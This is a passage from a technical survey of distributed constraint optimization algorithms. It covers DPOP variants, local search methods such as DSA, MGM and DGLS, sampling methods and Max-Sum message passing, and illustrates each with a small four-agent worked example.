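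With ten values per variable and a width of 8, the largest table has 10^8 entries. At four bytes each, that is 400 megabytes, which takes almost an hour to send over a one-megabit-per-second link. A width of 9 would make it 4 gigabytes. The agent can calculate many entries at once, and *Accelerating Exact and Approximate Inference for (Distributed) Discrete Optimization with GPUs* (2016) uses graphics processors for this, but the tables stay the same size. DPOP always fills in the whole table, even when a search algorithm might skip most combinations.

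### DPOP against search

In their first experiments, Petcu and Faltings found optimal allocations for a grid of 400 sensors with up to 40 targets, each needing three sensors. Earlier work with AWC, a constraint satisfaction algorithm, had stopped at 100 sensors and 18 targets, beyond which the problems became intractable. Because AWC doesn't search for the optimum, the comparison is little evidence of DPOP's advantage over search algorithms that do. The larger grid was also less crowded, with at most 10 targets per 100 sensors instead of 18.

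The comparison with ADOPT used the corridor problems of Maheswaran and colleagues, in which four sensors have to watch a square together. The corridors had the shapes of four letters, and the problems had about 16 variables. These are the numbers of messages for DPOP and for the best and worst of four versions of ADOPT, which differed in their trees and starting bounds:

| Corridor | ADOPT, best version | ADOPT, worst version | DPOP |
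|---|---|---|---|
| L | 82 | 626 | 30 |
| Z | 92 | 1,112 | 30 |
| T | 95 | 1,841 | 18 |
| H | 255 | 1,898 | 30 |

The width was only 2, so no table had more than 64 entries.

DPOP also solved a meeting problem with 200 agents, 101 meetings and 270 variables in 610 messages. The largest problem ADOPT had solved had 47 variables. DPOP's largest table had about 262,000 entries, but Petcu and Faltings thought most such tables passed between variables of the same agent and so never crossed the network.

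Petcu later ran DPOP and ADOPT on meeting-scheduling problems with 16 to 196 variables, and stopped ADOPT after two hours or five million messages. ADOPT solved none with more than 36 variables. DPOP sent much less data in total despite its larger tables, probably because ADOPT attaches a context to each of its many messages.

These problems suited DPOP because their widths were between 2 and 5. On dense graphs, search can do far better. In *Solving Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems Using Logic Programming*, Le, Son and colleagues (2017) generated random problems with six values per variable, a constraint density of 0.6 and many forbidden combinations. On a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, DPOP ran out of memory on all 50 instances with 20 variables. AFB, the search algorithm that collects bounds in parallel, solved them all in an average of 73 milliseconds of simulated time.

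Researchers have since built many variants of DPOP. Some deal with changing problems, dishonest agents or, as in *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014), private data. Most of the others try to keep the tables small.

### Trading memory for messages

An agent can send a large table one slice at a time. In the four-agent instance, x2 could request x3's costs with x1 at 0, and then with x1 at 1. Agent x3 would send (2, 2) and then (2, 0), two tables of two entries instead of one table of four.

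MB-DPOP (memory-bounded DPOP) limits each table to k dimensions, where the user chooses k. Wherever a separator has more than k members, MB-DPOP groups the agents in that area into clusters. The agents in each cluster select which variables to fix so that no table exceeds the limit. The agent at the top of the cluster then tries every combination of values for those variables and records the best result. Outside the clusters, the agents use ordinary DPOP.

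Fixing c variables takes d^c rounds of messages. With ten values and a width of 8, a limit of three dimensions shrinks the largest table from 100 million entries to 1,000. If fixing five variables is enough, the agents need 10^5 = 100,000 rounds. They then have to repeat the round for the best combination, because they need its tables and have kept only those from the latest round.

Petcu found that even with a limit of one dimension, MB-DPOP improved on ADOPT by three orders of magnitude on the largest meeting problems that ADOPT could solve.

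MB-DPOP wastes some of this effort because every branch of a cluster works through all the combinations, including those that differ only in variables irrelevant to that branch. *RMB-DPOP* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a cluster with two branches and a limit of two dimensions. MB-DPOP fixes six variables with three values each, so each branch goes through 3^6 = 729 rounds. The refined version, RMB-DPOP, chooses variables that reduce as many tables as possible and needs to fix only five. Four of them are relevant to one branch and two to the other, so the branches need at most 81 and 9 rounds. RMB-DPOP also reuses a branch's last result if none of the fixed variables relevant to that branch has changed.

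Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms on random problems with three values per variable, a density of 0.2 and a 30-minute limit. DPOP, which they restricted to nine dimensions, could not solve problems with more than 22 agents. Neither could PT-FB, a search algorithm that uses forward bounding on a pseudo-tree. MB-DPOP reached 26 agents with a limit of three dimensions and 30 with a limit of nine. At a density of 0.5, the refined version, RMB-DPOP, solved over 90 per cent of the problems within 15 minutes with nine dimensions, compared with under 80 per cent for MB-DPOP. All these problems had only a few dozen agents.

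The hybrid algorithm in *HS-CAI* (2019) avoids going through every combination. The agents use a search to choose which combinations to calculate tables for, and the tables give the search better bounds.

### Centralising the dense parts

An agent can also pass on its constraints without combining them. Suppose it has pairwise constraints with eight agents above it, and every variable has ten values. The combined table would have 10^8 entries, but the eight separate tables would have only 100 each, or 800 in total.

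*PC-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Mailler, 2007) uses this to centralise only the dense parts of a problem. The agents in a cluster pass their tables up to the agent at the top, which solves the cluster by any centralised method, once for each combination of values in its own separator. That agent then continues with DPOP. The number of messages remains linear, and the user can limit their size in advance.

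As with OptAPO, the earlier algorithm with mediators, the agents lose some privacy and share the work less evenly, and the agent at the top may have to do an exponential amount of computation. However, some of the tables it receives already combine several constraints, which can hide the original costs.

PC-DPOP centralises much less of a problem than OptAPO does. Petcu compared the two on meeting-scheduling problems with 16 to 196 variables. OptAPO finished only the smallest ones, and it gathered almost the whole problem in at least one agent. PC-DPOP solved even the hardest, and with a limit of two dimensions it placed at most 10 per cent of a problem with any one agent.

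### Leaving out rows

DPOP's tables have a row for every combination of values, including impossible ones. Suppose nine servers must each run a different one of nine services. Before the lowest server removes its own variable, its table has 9^9 rows, about 387 million. Only 9! = 362,880 of them, less than 0.1 per cent, satisfy that constraint.

H-DPOP, another variant in Petcu's dissertation, stores only the valid rows. It keeps them in a decision diagram, a graph in which each path is one valid combination and paths that end with the same steps share that part of the graph. This made messages more than 99 per cent smaller in some tests.

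Le and colleagues used a general-purpose solver to do the pruning. In their algorithm, ASP-DPOP, each agent writes its constraints in answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and the solver produces only the valid rows. ASP-DPOP solved all the 20-variable problems on which DPOP had run out of memory, in an average of 1.8 seconds. On a power-network problem with 50 variables and 11 values per variable, its largest message had 22 entries, compared with 161,051 for DPOP. AFB, the fastest algorithm on the small random problems, ran out of time on every power-network problem.

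The gains disappear when the constraints forbid few combinations. On random problems with 15 variables and 30 per cent of the combinations forbidden, ASP-DPOP solved 18 per cent of the instances and DPOP solved 90 per cent.

H-DPOP was faster than ASP-DPOP on the random problems, but its agents used the constraints between their neighbours, which they would not normally know. When Le and colleagues took this information away, H-DPOP solved none of the problems with 20 variables.

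Many valid rows are also unnecessary because their costs are too high to be part of the optimum. In O-DPOP, the best complete method in Ottens's courier tests, an agent asks its children for one row at a time, and they send the rows in order of increasing cost. The cost of the latest row is therefore a lower bound on the costs of all later rows. In the four-agent instance, x3 first sends a cost of 0 for x1 = x2 = 1, and x4 sends a cost of 0 for x2 = 1. Agent x2 can then send x1 a cost of 0 for x1 = 1, and x1 can stop because no solution can have a lower cost. The agents have sent three rows instead of eight. In the worst case they still send every row, each in a separate message.

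### Approximate tables

If a nearly optimal answer is good enough, agents can drop dimensions from their tables. In A-DPOP, an agent whose table would exceed the size limit drops some variables and sends a lower and an upper bound for each remaining row, to cover the best and worst cases for the dropped variables.

With a limit of one dimension on the four-agent instance, x3 drops x1 from its table. It reports a cost of exactly 2 if x2 is 0, and between 0 and 2 if x2 is 1. After adding the other costs, x2 reports a total between 2 and 4 if x1 is 0, and between 0 and 2 if x1 is 1. The root chooses 1 and the agents reach the optimum, but the bounds guarantee only that the solution's cost is within 2 of the optimal cost.

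Petcu tested A-DPOP on a meeting problem with 70 agents, 140 variables and a width of 7. The aim was to maximise utility:

| Dimensions allowed | Numbers sent in total | Utility below the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,104 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 130,912 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 1,808,904 | 0.3% |
| 7 | 3,614,064 | 0 |

Gaining the last 3 per cent of the utility took about 1,700 times as much data. This result comes from a single problem, and the loss could be much larger where a dropped variable strongly affects the costs.

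Another approach is to keep all the dimensions and compress the table. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) does this in probabilistic models for variable elimination, the centralised method that DPOP distributes. It stores each table as a tensor train, which has a small matrix for each value of each variable. Multiplying the matrices for a combination of values in order gives that combination's entry. With matrices of at most 10 by 10, a table over eight variables with ten values each takes at most 8 × 10 × 100 = 8,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Each compression can introduce an error, so this method doesn't guarantee an exact answer either.

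## Approximate solutions by local search and sampling

Local search avoids exponential tables and exponential numbers of messages by working on a single complete assignment. Every agent starts with a value, usually random, and changes it when another value would lower the cost of its own constraints. In each round, an agent sends a few messages to each neighbour and does a little arithmetic, however many agents there are. However, the agents may stop at a local optimum, and they usually cannot tell how much worse it is than the best solution.

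Neighbours that change at the same time can also make the solution worse, because each calculates its improvement as if the other did not change. Pearce, Maheswaran and Tambe (2004) give the example of two agents that each control a traffic light in *DCOP Games for Multi-agent Coordination*. Two red lights score 0, one green light scores 1, and two green lights score −1,000. When both lights are red, either agent can raise the score to 1 by switching to green alone, but if both switch, the score falls to −1,000. The two basic local-search algorithms, DSA and MGM, deal with this problem differently.

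### DSA

The Distributed Stochastic Algorithm (DSA) makes collisions less likely by having agents hold back at random. Each agent picks a random value, sends it to its neighbours, and then repeats three steps:

1. Collect the neighbours' latest values and find the value that would now cost least.
2. If that value is better than the current one, switch to it with probability p. Otherwise keep the current value.
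3. If the value has changed, send the new one to the neighbours.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared five versions, A to E, in *Distributed stochastic search and distributed breakout* (2005). Version A follows the steps above. In versions B and C, an agent can also switch, with probability p, to a different value that is equally good. Version B allows this only if the agent still has a violated constraint, while C always allows it. Versions D and E treat ties like B and C respectively, but the agent always switches if doing so brings an improvement.

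The choice of p strongly affects performance. Suppose two agents have the same colour, two colours are available, and each switches with probability p to avoid the clash. They solve the problem in a given round if exactly one switches, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This takes two rounds on average with p = 0.5 and between five and six with p = 0.9. With p = 1, both switch every round and the clash never ends. In experiments on larger networks, solution quality fell abruptly from near-optimal to worse than random once p passed a critical level.

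The four-agent instance shows the same effect. If x1 is 1 and the others are 0, the total is 6. Switching x1 to 0 would lower it by 2, and switching x3 to 1 would lower it by 1. If only x1 switches, the agents reach all zeros, which no version can leave because every agent's alternative there is strictly worse. If only x3 switches, further improvements lead to all ones, the optimum. If both switch, they face the same choice with their roles exchanged. From this start, Version A therefore finds the optimum half the time for any p between 0 and 1, and with p = 1 it never settles.

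### MGM

MGM (Maximum Gain Message) prevents collisions altogether. In each round an agent does the following:

1. Send its value to its neighbours and receive theirs.
2. Find its best value and its gain, the amount this value would save on its own constraints.
3. Send the gain to its neighbours and receive theirs.
4. Switch if its gain is above zero and larger than every neighbour's. A fixed order of the agents settles ties.

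Suppose that the four agents start at (1, 1, 0, 0), with a total cost of 6:

| Agent | Cost of its constraints now | Cost if it switches alone | Gain | Largest gain among its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| x2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Agents x3 and x4 share no constraint, so both switch and reach the optimum in one round. The total cost falls by 4 + 2 = 6, the sum of their gains. Pearce and colleagues prove that the reduction always equals the sum of the movers' gains. Two neighbours never move in the same round, so at most one value changes in each constraint, and each mover calculates its gain exactly. The total cost therefore falls in every round until no agent can improve.

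If all agents start at 0, every gain is zero, so no agent changes its value. Of the 16 possible starts, MGM reaches the optimum from the 11 in which at least two agents hold the value 1. It ends at all zeros from the other five.

A round of MGM takes two messages per neighbour instead of DSA's one, and its more cautious moves often lead to worse solutions. Pearce and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on each of ten random graphs with 40 agents, three values per agent and 120 constraints. DSA with a well-chosen p did better on graph colouring and on problems with random rewards. MGM did better on a high-stakes problem where two neighbours with the same value usually lost 1,000. On that problem, every version of DSA had a negative total for the first few message exchanges. MGM is safer if the agents may have to act on whatever assignment they hold when communication fails.

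DSA can also be anytime if the agents remember the best assignment they have visited. No single agent knows the total cost, so the agents need a way to find out which round was best. In a method that Roie Zivan, Steven Okamoto and Hilla Peled published in 2014, the agents add up their costs along a tree and the root announces the best round so far.

### Moving in pairs

Letting two agents change together removes some local optima. In MGM-2, each agent becomes an offerer with a user-chosen probability. An offerer picks one neighbour at random and sends it a list of joint moves. A neighbour that is not an offerer compares the best joint move with what it could gain alone, and accepts or declines. Pairs and single agents then announce their gains, and a pair moves only if its gain is larger than that of every other neighbour. A round takes five exchanges of messages, for values, offers, replies,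 gains and confirmations.

Letting two participants change their values together helps with the meeting problem of Ann, Bo and Cy. Every valid plan in that problem is a local optimum because each participant holds a private copy of the meeting time. The worst plan puts M1 at 9 and M2 at 11, for a cost of 7. Moving both copies of M2 to 10 together lowers the cost to 3. Moving the copies of M1 to 11 then gives the optimal cost of 1.

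But the order of the moves matters. If M1 moves first, to 10, then M2's best remaining time is 9 and the cost is 2. From there, the agents can reach the optimum only by changing all four copies together.

In the tests by Pearce and colleagues, MGM-2 started more slowly than MGM but overtook it after about thirty message exchanges on all three kinds of problem. They also tried a randomised counterpart, SCA-2, in which agents without a partner switch with a fixed probability, as in DSA. SCA-2 also started behind DSA and eventually passed it.

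### k-optimality

An assignment is k-optimal if no group of k or fewer agents can lower the total by changing their values together. A local optimum is 1-optimal, and in a problem with n agents, only a global optimum is n-optimal. DSA and MGM search for 1-optimal assignments, and MGM-2 searches for 2-optimal ones.

In the four-agent instance, at least three agents (x1, x2 and x3) must change their values together to lower the total from all zeros. All zeros is therefore 2-optimal but not 3-optimal, and MGM-2 gets stuck there just as MGM does.

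Local search has fewer assignments to get stuck in when larger groups of agents can change their values together. Pearce and colleagues use the theory of error-correcting codes to limit the number of k-optimal assignments, assuming that every group has a unique best reply to the other agents' values. Two 2-optimal assignments must then differ in at least three values. With 40 agents and three possible values each, every 2-optimal assignment has 80 others that differ from it in a single value, and no assignment can differ in a single value from two 2-optimal ones. There are therefore at most 3^40 / 81 = 3^36 2-optimal assignments, compared with a limit of 3^39 for 1-optimal assignments. On problems with 12 agents, small enough to check every assignment, the 2-optimal assignments were also better on average than the 1-optimal ones.

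The effort grows quickly with k. Among 120 agents there are 7,140 pairs but 280,840 groups of three, and a group of three with ten values each has 1,000 joint choices. Some later algorithms form groups by distance in the constraint graph instead of size. In the four-agent instance, x2 and its direct neighbours include all four agents, so searching that group finds the optimum at once.

### Guarantees for k-optimal assignments

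In 2007, Pearce and Tambe, in *Quality Guarantees on k-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, proved the first limits on how bad a k-optimal assignment can be. They maximise rewards, and if every constraint involves two agents, the result is

R(a) ≥ (k − 1) / (2n − k − 1) × R(a*),

where a is any k-optimal assignment, a* is a global optimum and R is the total reward. The rewards must not be negative, and k must be at least 2 and less than n. Problems with infinite costs are excluded, but finite costs can be turned into non-negative rewards by subtracting them from a large enough constant. A more general formula covers constraints with up to m agents, as long as k is at least m.

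The proof considers what would happen if a group of k agents switched to their optimal values. Take five agents with a constraint between every pair, and k = 3. There are ten groups of three, and none of them can improve on a by switching. Each constraint lies entirely inside the switching group in three of the ten cases, where it earns its optimal reward. It lies entirely outside in one case, where it earns the same as before. In the other six cases one end has switched, and the proof counts the reward as zero. Adding up all ten cases gives

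10 R(a) ≥ 3 R(a*) + R(a),

so R(a) is at least a third of the optimum.

We can apply the bound to the four-agent instance by subtracting each cost from 2 to get a reward. The optimum then has a total reward of 8, and the all-zeros assignment has 4. With n = 4 and k = 2, the guarantee is 1/5 of the optimal reward, or 1.6, while all zeros achieves half the optimal reward. The guarantee corresponds to a cost of at most 6.4, which excludes only the three assignments that cost 7.

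The guarantee weakens as the number of agents grows. For 100 agents, it is about 1 per cent when k = 3, and a guarantee of 50 per cent requires k = 67. It cannot be improved without further information, because Pearce and Tambe construct problems in which a k-optimal assignment only just meets it. Knowing the graph can raise the guarantee a lot. In a ring, it is (k − 1) / (k + 1), which is 50 per cent for k = 3 whatever the number of agents. In a star, where the other agents share constraints only with the central agent, it is (k − 1) / (n − 1).

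A better assignment can be hard to find even when the guarantee is weak. Pearce and Tambe also calculate what share of all assignments a k-optimal one must equal or beat. For ten fully connected agents with two values each, a 7-optimal assignment is guaranteed only 50 per cent of the optimal reward, but it is at least as good as 94.5 per cent of all assignments. A 3-optimal assignment in a ring of ten has the same reward guarantee, but it is only guaranteed to be at least as good as 69 per cent of assignments.

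Bowring, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms*, strengthen the bound when the range of rewards is known. If the smallest reward on each constraint is at least half the largest, the six cases that the earlier proof counts as zero also contribute to the bound. With k = 3, the guarantee then rises from 1/3 to 2/3 for five agents and from 12.5 to 56.25 per cent for ten.

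They also prove bounds for problems with hard constraints, provided that a valid solution exists and the hard constraints connect no more than k agents into any one cluster. Without the second condition, the agents could get stuck in an invalid assignment that no group of k can repair. This condition is hard to meet in scheduling. With private copies, the hard constraints in the problem of Ann, Bo and Cy connect all four variables, so the bounds don't apply to MGM-2 there.

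### Escaping with penalties

Agents can also escape a local optimum by changing the costs. The distributed breakout algorithm (1996) does this for constraint satisfaction. Every constraint starts with a weight of 1, and the agents use moves like those of MGM to reduce the total weight of violated constraints. If an agent has a violated constraint and neither it nor any neighbour can improve, it adds 1 to the weight of each of its violated constraints. Eventually, these weights grow large enough that some agent can reduce the total by changing its value.

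Zhang and Wittenburg (2002), in *Distributed Breakout Revisited*, proved that the distributed breakout algorithm finds a solution in O(n²) steps if the graph of n agents has no cycles. It may run forever on graphs with cycles, so they proposed two randomised versions that avoided this in their experiments.

Optimisation needs a broader rule, because a constraint can have many different costs and it is unclear which of them count as violations. The Generalized Distributed Breakout Algorithm (GDBA), which Okamoto, Zivan and Nahon published in 2016, leaves the user three choices:

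- whether a constraint counts as violated when its cost is above zero, above its minimum, or at its maximum;
- whether to penalise only the current entry of the cost table, a row or column, or the whole table;
- whether to add the penalty to the cost or multiply the cost by 1 plus the penalty.

In the four-agent instance, the second choice decides whether the agents can leave all zeros. Multiplying whole tables does not help. An agent that switches alone doubles the cost of each of its constraints from 1 to 2, and multiplying a table leaves this ratio unchanged. Penalising only the current entry does work:

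| Round | Values of x1, x2, x3, x4 | True total | Penalised cost of two zeros | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | all add a penalty |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | all add a penalty |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 | x2 switches |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 7 | 3 | x1 and x4 switch |
| 5 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 3 | x3 switches |
| 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | |

In round 3, x2 has a penalised cost of 9 if it stays at 0 and a cost of 6 if it switches, so it switches. This raises the true total to 7, but two rounds later the agents are at the optimum. They stay there because every constraint is at its minimum cost, so none is penalised.

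### DGLS

GDBA does well on problems where many entries of each table share the lowest cost, such as graph colouring, but on other problems it is often little better than DSA. *GDBA Revisited* traces this to three faults in its best-known version, which multiplies whole tables whenever a cost is above the minimum. First, if costs vary widely, almost every constraint is above its minimum almost all the time, so nearly all receive similar penalties, which largely cancel out. Second, the penalties never shrink. Third, an agent may penalise a constraint when the agent at the other end does not, and from then on the two work with different costs.

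The paper's algorithm, Distributed Guided Local Search (DGLS), has a repair for each fault:

- **Selective penalties.** An agent that is stuck penalises a constraint with probability (current cost − lowest cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost). A constraint at its minimum never gets a penalty and one at its maximum always does. At all zeros in the four-agent instance, the probability is 1/2.
- **Decay.** In every round, agents multiply all existing penalties by a number γ between 0 and 1.
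- **Synchronised updates.** An agent that penalises a constraint notifies the agent at the other end, and both make the same change to their tables.

Decay puts a ceiling on the penalties. Even if an entry receives a new penalty in every round, its total is at most

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 10 for γ = 0.9. With multiplied penalties, a cost can therefore appear at most 3 or 11 times as large as it is. An added penalty of 10 would make little difference to a cost of 100, which may be one reason why the versions that multiply did best. These versions penalise every entry that contains the neighbour's current value. Adding the same penalty to a whole table has no effect on any comparison, and the paper proves that this version of DGLS is identical to MGM.

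The tests covered 100 random instances of each kind of problem. Every algorithm ran 20 times on each instance, for up to 1,000 rounds, and the results compare the best solutions found so far. The random, scale-free and lattice problems had ten values per variable and costs from 0 to 100. (A scale-free network has a few agents with very many neighbours.) The strongest rival was damped Max-Sum, a message-passing algorithm that blends each new message with the previous one:

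| Problem | Size | Improvement of DGLS over damped Max-Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Random and scale-free networks | 120 agents | none or slight |
| Square lattices | 10 × 10 agents | 3.77–6.03% |
| Meeting scheduling | 20 meetings, 90 people | 5.47–9.45% |
| Weighted graph colouring | 120 agents | 61.24–66.30% |

Each range covers two settings of damped Max-Sum. The colouring margin probably looks so large partly because good colourings leave few clashes, so avoiding a few more makes a big relative difference. GDBA beat every algorithm except DGLS on the colouring and meeting problems. DGLS used γ = 0.5 for the problems with widely varying costs and γ = 0.9 for the meeting and colouring problems, so users may have to tune γ. The optimal costs are unknown, so the results do not show how much room for improvement remains.

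The paper also tested DGLS on sparse random problems with one repair removed at a time. Selective penalties mattered most, and without them DGLS was only slightly better than DSA. Without decay, DGLS improved much more slowly. Synchronising the updates gave a smaller but consistent gain.

### Local search as a game

Synchronised penalties preserve a useful property of DCOPs. If each agent considers only the cost of its own constraints, then when one agent changes its value, its own cost and the total cost change by the same amount, because no other constraints are affected. Game theorists call a game with this property an exact potential game, and the total cost is its potential. If the two agents sharing a constraint had different penalties for it, one could lower its own cost while raising the other's, and the property would fail.

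A pure Nash equilibrium is an assignment in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing alone. Every global optimum of a DCOP is a pure Nash equilibrium, since an agent that lowered its own cost would also lower the total. An equilibrium may not be a global optimum, because it rules out only changes by single agents. The equilibria of a DCOP are exactly its local optima. The four-agent instance has two, all zeros and all ones.

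This means that any method for finding equilibria can serve as a local search. Zilberstein, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization via Online Learning and Iterative Pricing*, adapt several that have worked well in large games, mainly versions of regret matching. An agent's regret for a value is the total it would have saved so far by always choosing that value, given what its neighbours did. In each round the agent does the following:

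1. Send its value to its neighbours and receive theirs.
2. For each possible value, add to its regret the current cost minus what that value would have cost.
3. Choose the next value at random, with probabilities proportional to the positive regrets. If no regret is positive, all values are equally likely.

Suppose all four agents start at 0. Switching would have raised every agent's cost, so no regret is positive and all four choose at random. Suppose they choose (1, 1, 0, 0). Agent x3 now has a cost of 4, but its cost would have been 0 with the value 1. Its regret for 1 was −2 after the first round and is now −2 + 4 = 2, so it is certain to choose 1 next. Agent x4's regret for 1 is now −1 + 2 = 1, so it is also certain to choose 1. Agents x1 and x2 still have no positive regret and choose at random again, with a one-in-four chance of reaching the optimum.

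Even if they do, x1 and x2 will choose at random again in the next round, so the agents have to keep a record of the best assignment found. The theory guarantees that an agent's average regret per round approaches zero, at a rate of about 1/√T after T rounds, but it does not guarantee the quality of any particular assignment.

Zilberstein and colleagues tested these methods on 60 graph-colouring problems with three colours and 10 to 100 agents, half on random graphs and half on scale-free networks. Each algorithm ran ten times on each problem, for up to 30 seconds per run. Regret matching and its relatives matched or beat MGM-2, GDBA and a version of Max-Sum, but not DSA. Most of the newer variants performed about equally well. Two common ways of making agents steadier, smoothing their probabilities and making them repeat their previous value more often, made regret matching worse.

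DSA was the best algorithm in these tests but trailed on graph colouring in *GDBA Revisited*. The two sets of tests used different versions of DSA and GDBA, different costs and different stopping rules. Neither compared DGLS with regret matching. The evidence for regret matching is stronger in satellite scheduling, where it worked well together with a pricing method.

### Sampling

Sampling algorithms also choose values at random, but use statistics from many complete assignments to guide the search. DUCT, which Ottens, Dimitrakakis and Faltings published in 2012, adapts a tree-search method from game-playing programs. The agents form a pseudo-tree. The root chooses a value and sends it to its children, and each agent below adds its own value and passes the list down. The agents at the bottom choose the values that cost least given the list they receive, and the costs are sent back up. For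 each combination of values it has received from the agents above, an agent records how often it has tried each of its own values and the lowest cost that resulted.

An agent then has to decide between trying the value that has done best and one it knows little about. In simplified form, it chooses the value d with the lowest score

μ(d) − √(2λ ln τ / τ(d)),

where μ(d) is the lowest cost found with d, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, τ(d) is the number of times the agent has tried d in this situation, τ is the total number of tries, and λ is the depth of the tree below. Suppose that λ is 1 and that an agent has tried one value 90 times, with a lowest cost of 0.30, and another 10 times, with a lowest cost of 0.35. The scores are about −0.02 and −0.61, so the agent tries the second value again.

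DUCT lets the user set an error and a probability of failure, and an agent stops when it estimates from its samples that its best value is within that error. The error margins shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. The guarantee depends on the samples being representative. If a single combination among a million is far better than the rest, a few thousand samples can easily miss it. Memory is another limit, since the number of situations an agent may have to record grows exponentially with its depth in the tree.

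Distributed Gibbs, which Nguyen, Yeoh and Lau published in 2013, needs only linear memory. Agents take turns choosing a value with probability proportional to e^(−cost), given their neighbours' current values, but agents on different branches of the pseudo-tree can choose at the same time. The agents remember the best assignment found so far.

Bad moves are unlikely but possible, so the agents can leave a local optimum. When every variable in the four-agent instance is 0, x4 switches with probability 27 per cent, x1 and x3 with 12 per cent each, and x2 with 5 per cent. In the long run, each assignment appears with frequency proportional to e^(−F), where F is its total cost, so the agents spend about 82 per cent of the time at the optimum and 1.5 per cent at all zeros.

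Nguyen and colleagues also proved a probabilistic bound. After 1/(s × δ) samples, the best assignment found is in the top fraction s of all assignments with probability at least 1 − δ. For the top 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this takes 1 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 2,000 samples. The bound is weak, because choosing complete assignments uniformly at random would give the same guarantee with 299 samples. An assignment in the top 1 per cent can also be far from the optimum, since with 120 agents and ten values each, the top 1 per cent contains 10^118 assignments.

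Hard constraints are a problem for both algorithms. DUCT's scores assume costs within a fixed range, so they cannot handle an infinite cost. A failed sample also gives little information about where the valid assignments are. In the meeting problem with private copies, only 6 of the 81 assignments are valid, and this share shrinks quickly as the number of meetings grows.

In Distributed Gibbs, a forbidden value has probability zero. Once the agents hold a valid plan for the meetings, they can never leave it, because changing any one copy breaks a hard constraint. The long-run frequencies above then no longer apply, and the agents may keep the worst plan forever. A finite penalty lets them change plans sometimes. With a penalty of 8 per broken rule, Ann's copy leaves the worst plan for 10 o'clock about once in 150 tries, and Bo's copy will then probably follow.

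## Approximate solutions by Max-Sum message passing

In Max-Sum, agents exchange estimates of the cost of each value, whereas in local search they exchange the values they hold. DPOP's tables also contain costs, but a Max-Sum message never covers more than one variable. With ten values per variable, a message has ten numbers however dense the graph is, but the estimates can be wrong.

Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues (2008), in *Decentralised Coordination of Low-Power Embedded Devices Using the Max-Sum Algorithm*, brought Max-Sum to DCOPs from information theory, where engineers use it to decode error-correcting codes. Max-Sum belongs to the belief propagation family of algorithms. Its name refers to maximising utility, but researchers keep the name even when they minimise costs.

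### The messages

Max-Sum runs on the factor graph, with messages between the variable nodes and the constraint nodes. All messages start at zero, and each round has three steps:

1. Each variable x sends each of its constraints f a number for every value d: Q(x→f)(d) = the sum of R(g→x)(d) over x's other constraints g, minus α.
2. Each constraint f sends each of its variables x a number for every value d: R(f→x)(d) = the minimum, over all values of f's other variables y, of f's cost plus the sum of Q(y→f)(y).
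3. Each agent adds up what its variable x has received, b(d) = the sum of R(f→x)(d) over all of x's constraints f, and chooses the value with the smallest b(d).

Step 1 leaves out the message from f, so f does not get its own information straight back. The constant α is usually the average of the numbers in the message. Subtracting it stops the numbers growing without limit, and it has no effect on the choices because only the differences between them matter. An infinite cost would make the average infinite, so hard constraints need a large finite penalty instead.

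### Max-Sum on the four-agent instance

In the first round, the constraint between x2 and x4 computes its message to x4 from its own table alone. If x4 is 0, the lowest possible cost is 1, with x2 at 0. If x4 is 1, the lowest possible cost is 0, with x2 at 1. The message to x4 is therefore (1, 0). All the constraints have the same table, so every variable receives (1, 0) from each of its constraints. Agent x2 has three constraints, so its messages add up to (3, 0). Every agent prefers 1, so the agents reach the optimum in one round.

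Unlike DSA and MGM, Max-Sum does not start from an assignment that it could get stuck in, and on this instance its messages converge to the same values whatever their initial values.

In round 2, x1 passes on to its constraint with x2 the (1, 0) it received from its constraint with x3. If x2 is 0, x1 can now choose 0 for 1 + 1 = 2 or 1 for 2 + 0 = 2, so the message to x2 becomes (2, 0). After this round, the constraints' messages no longer change. The table shows by how much each agent's estimate for 0 exceeds its estimate for 1:

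| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 2 onwards | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| True difference | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The estimate for x2 is too high by 1. If x2 is 0, the lowest-cost assignment is all zeros, which has a cost of 4, one for each constraint. But the messages that reach x2 through x1 and x3 both include the cost of the constraint between x1 and x3, so agent x2 counts it twice and gets 5. The error is harmless here because setting x2 to 1 is the right choice anyway.

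### Trees and cycles

This double counting cannot happen on a tree. Cutting any link splits a tree in two, so information cannot return by another route, and the message across the link can give the exact lowest cost of everything behind it. Max-Sum sends the same tables that DPOP sends on a tree, but in both directions, as if every agent were the root. The messages stop changing after a number of rounds proportional to the longest path, and each agent's choice is then optimal. If several assignments are optimal, agents might choose parts of different ones, so implementations usually add tiny random preferences to break ties.

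On a graph with cycles, an agent's own preference can come back to it as if it were new evidence. Suppose three agents, x1, x2 and x3, form a ring. Each can be 0 or 1, and each pair with the same value costs 1. Choosing 1 also costs x1 an extra 0.1, so the best assignments cost 1 and have x1 at 0. At first x1 prefers 0, and its messages lead x2 and x3 to prefer 1. Those two then pass the preference on to each other, and it reverses at every step. In round 4 it reaches x1 from both sides as a preference for 1, worth 0.1 from each. The total of 0.2 outweighs x1's own preference of 0.1, so x1 switches to 1. Three rounds later it switches back, and it keeps alternating forever.

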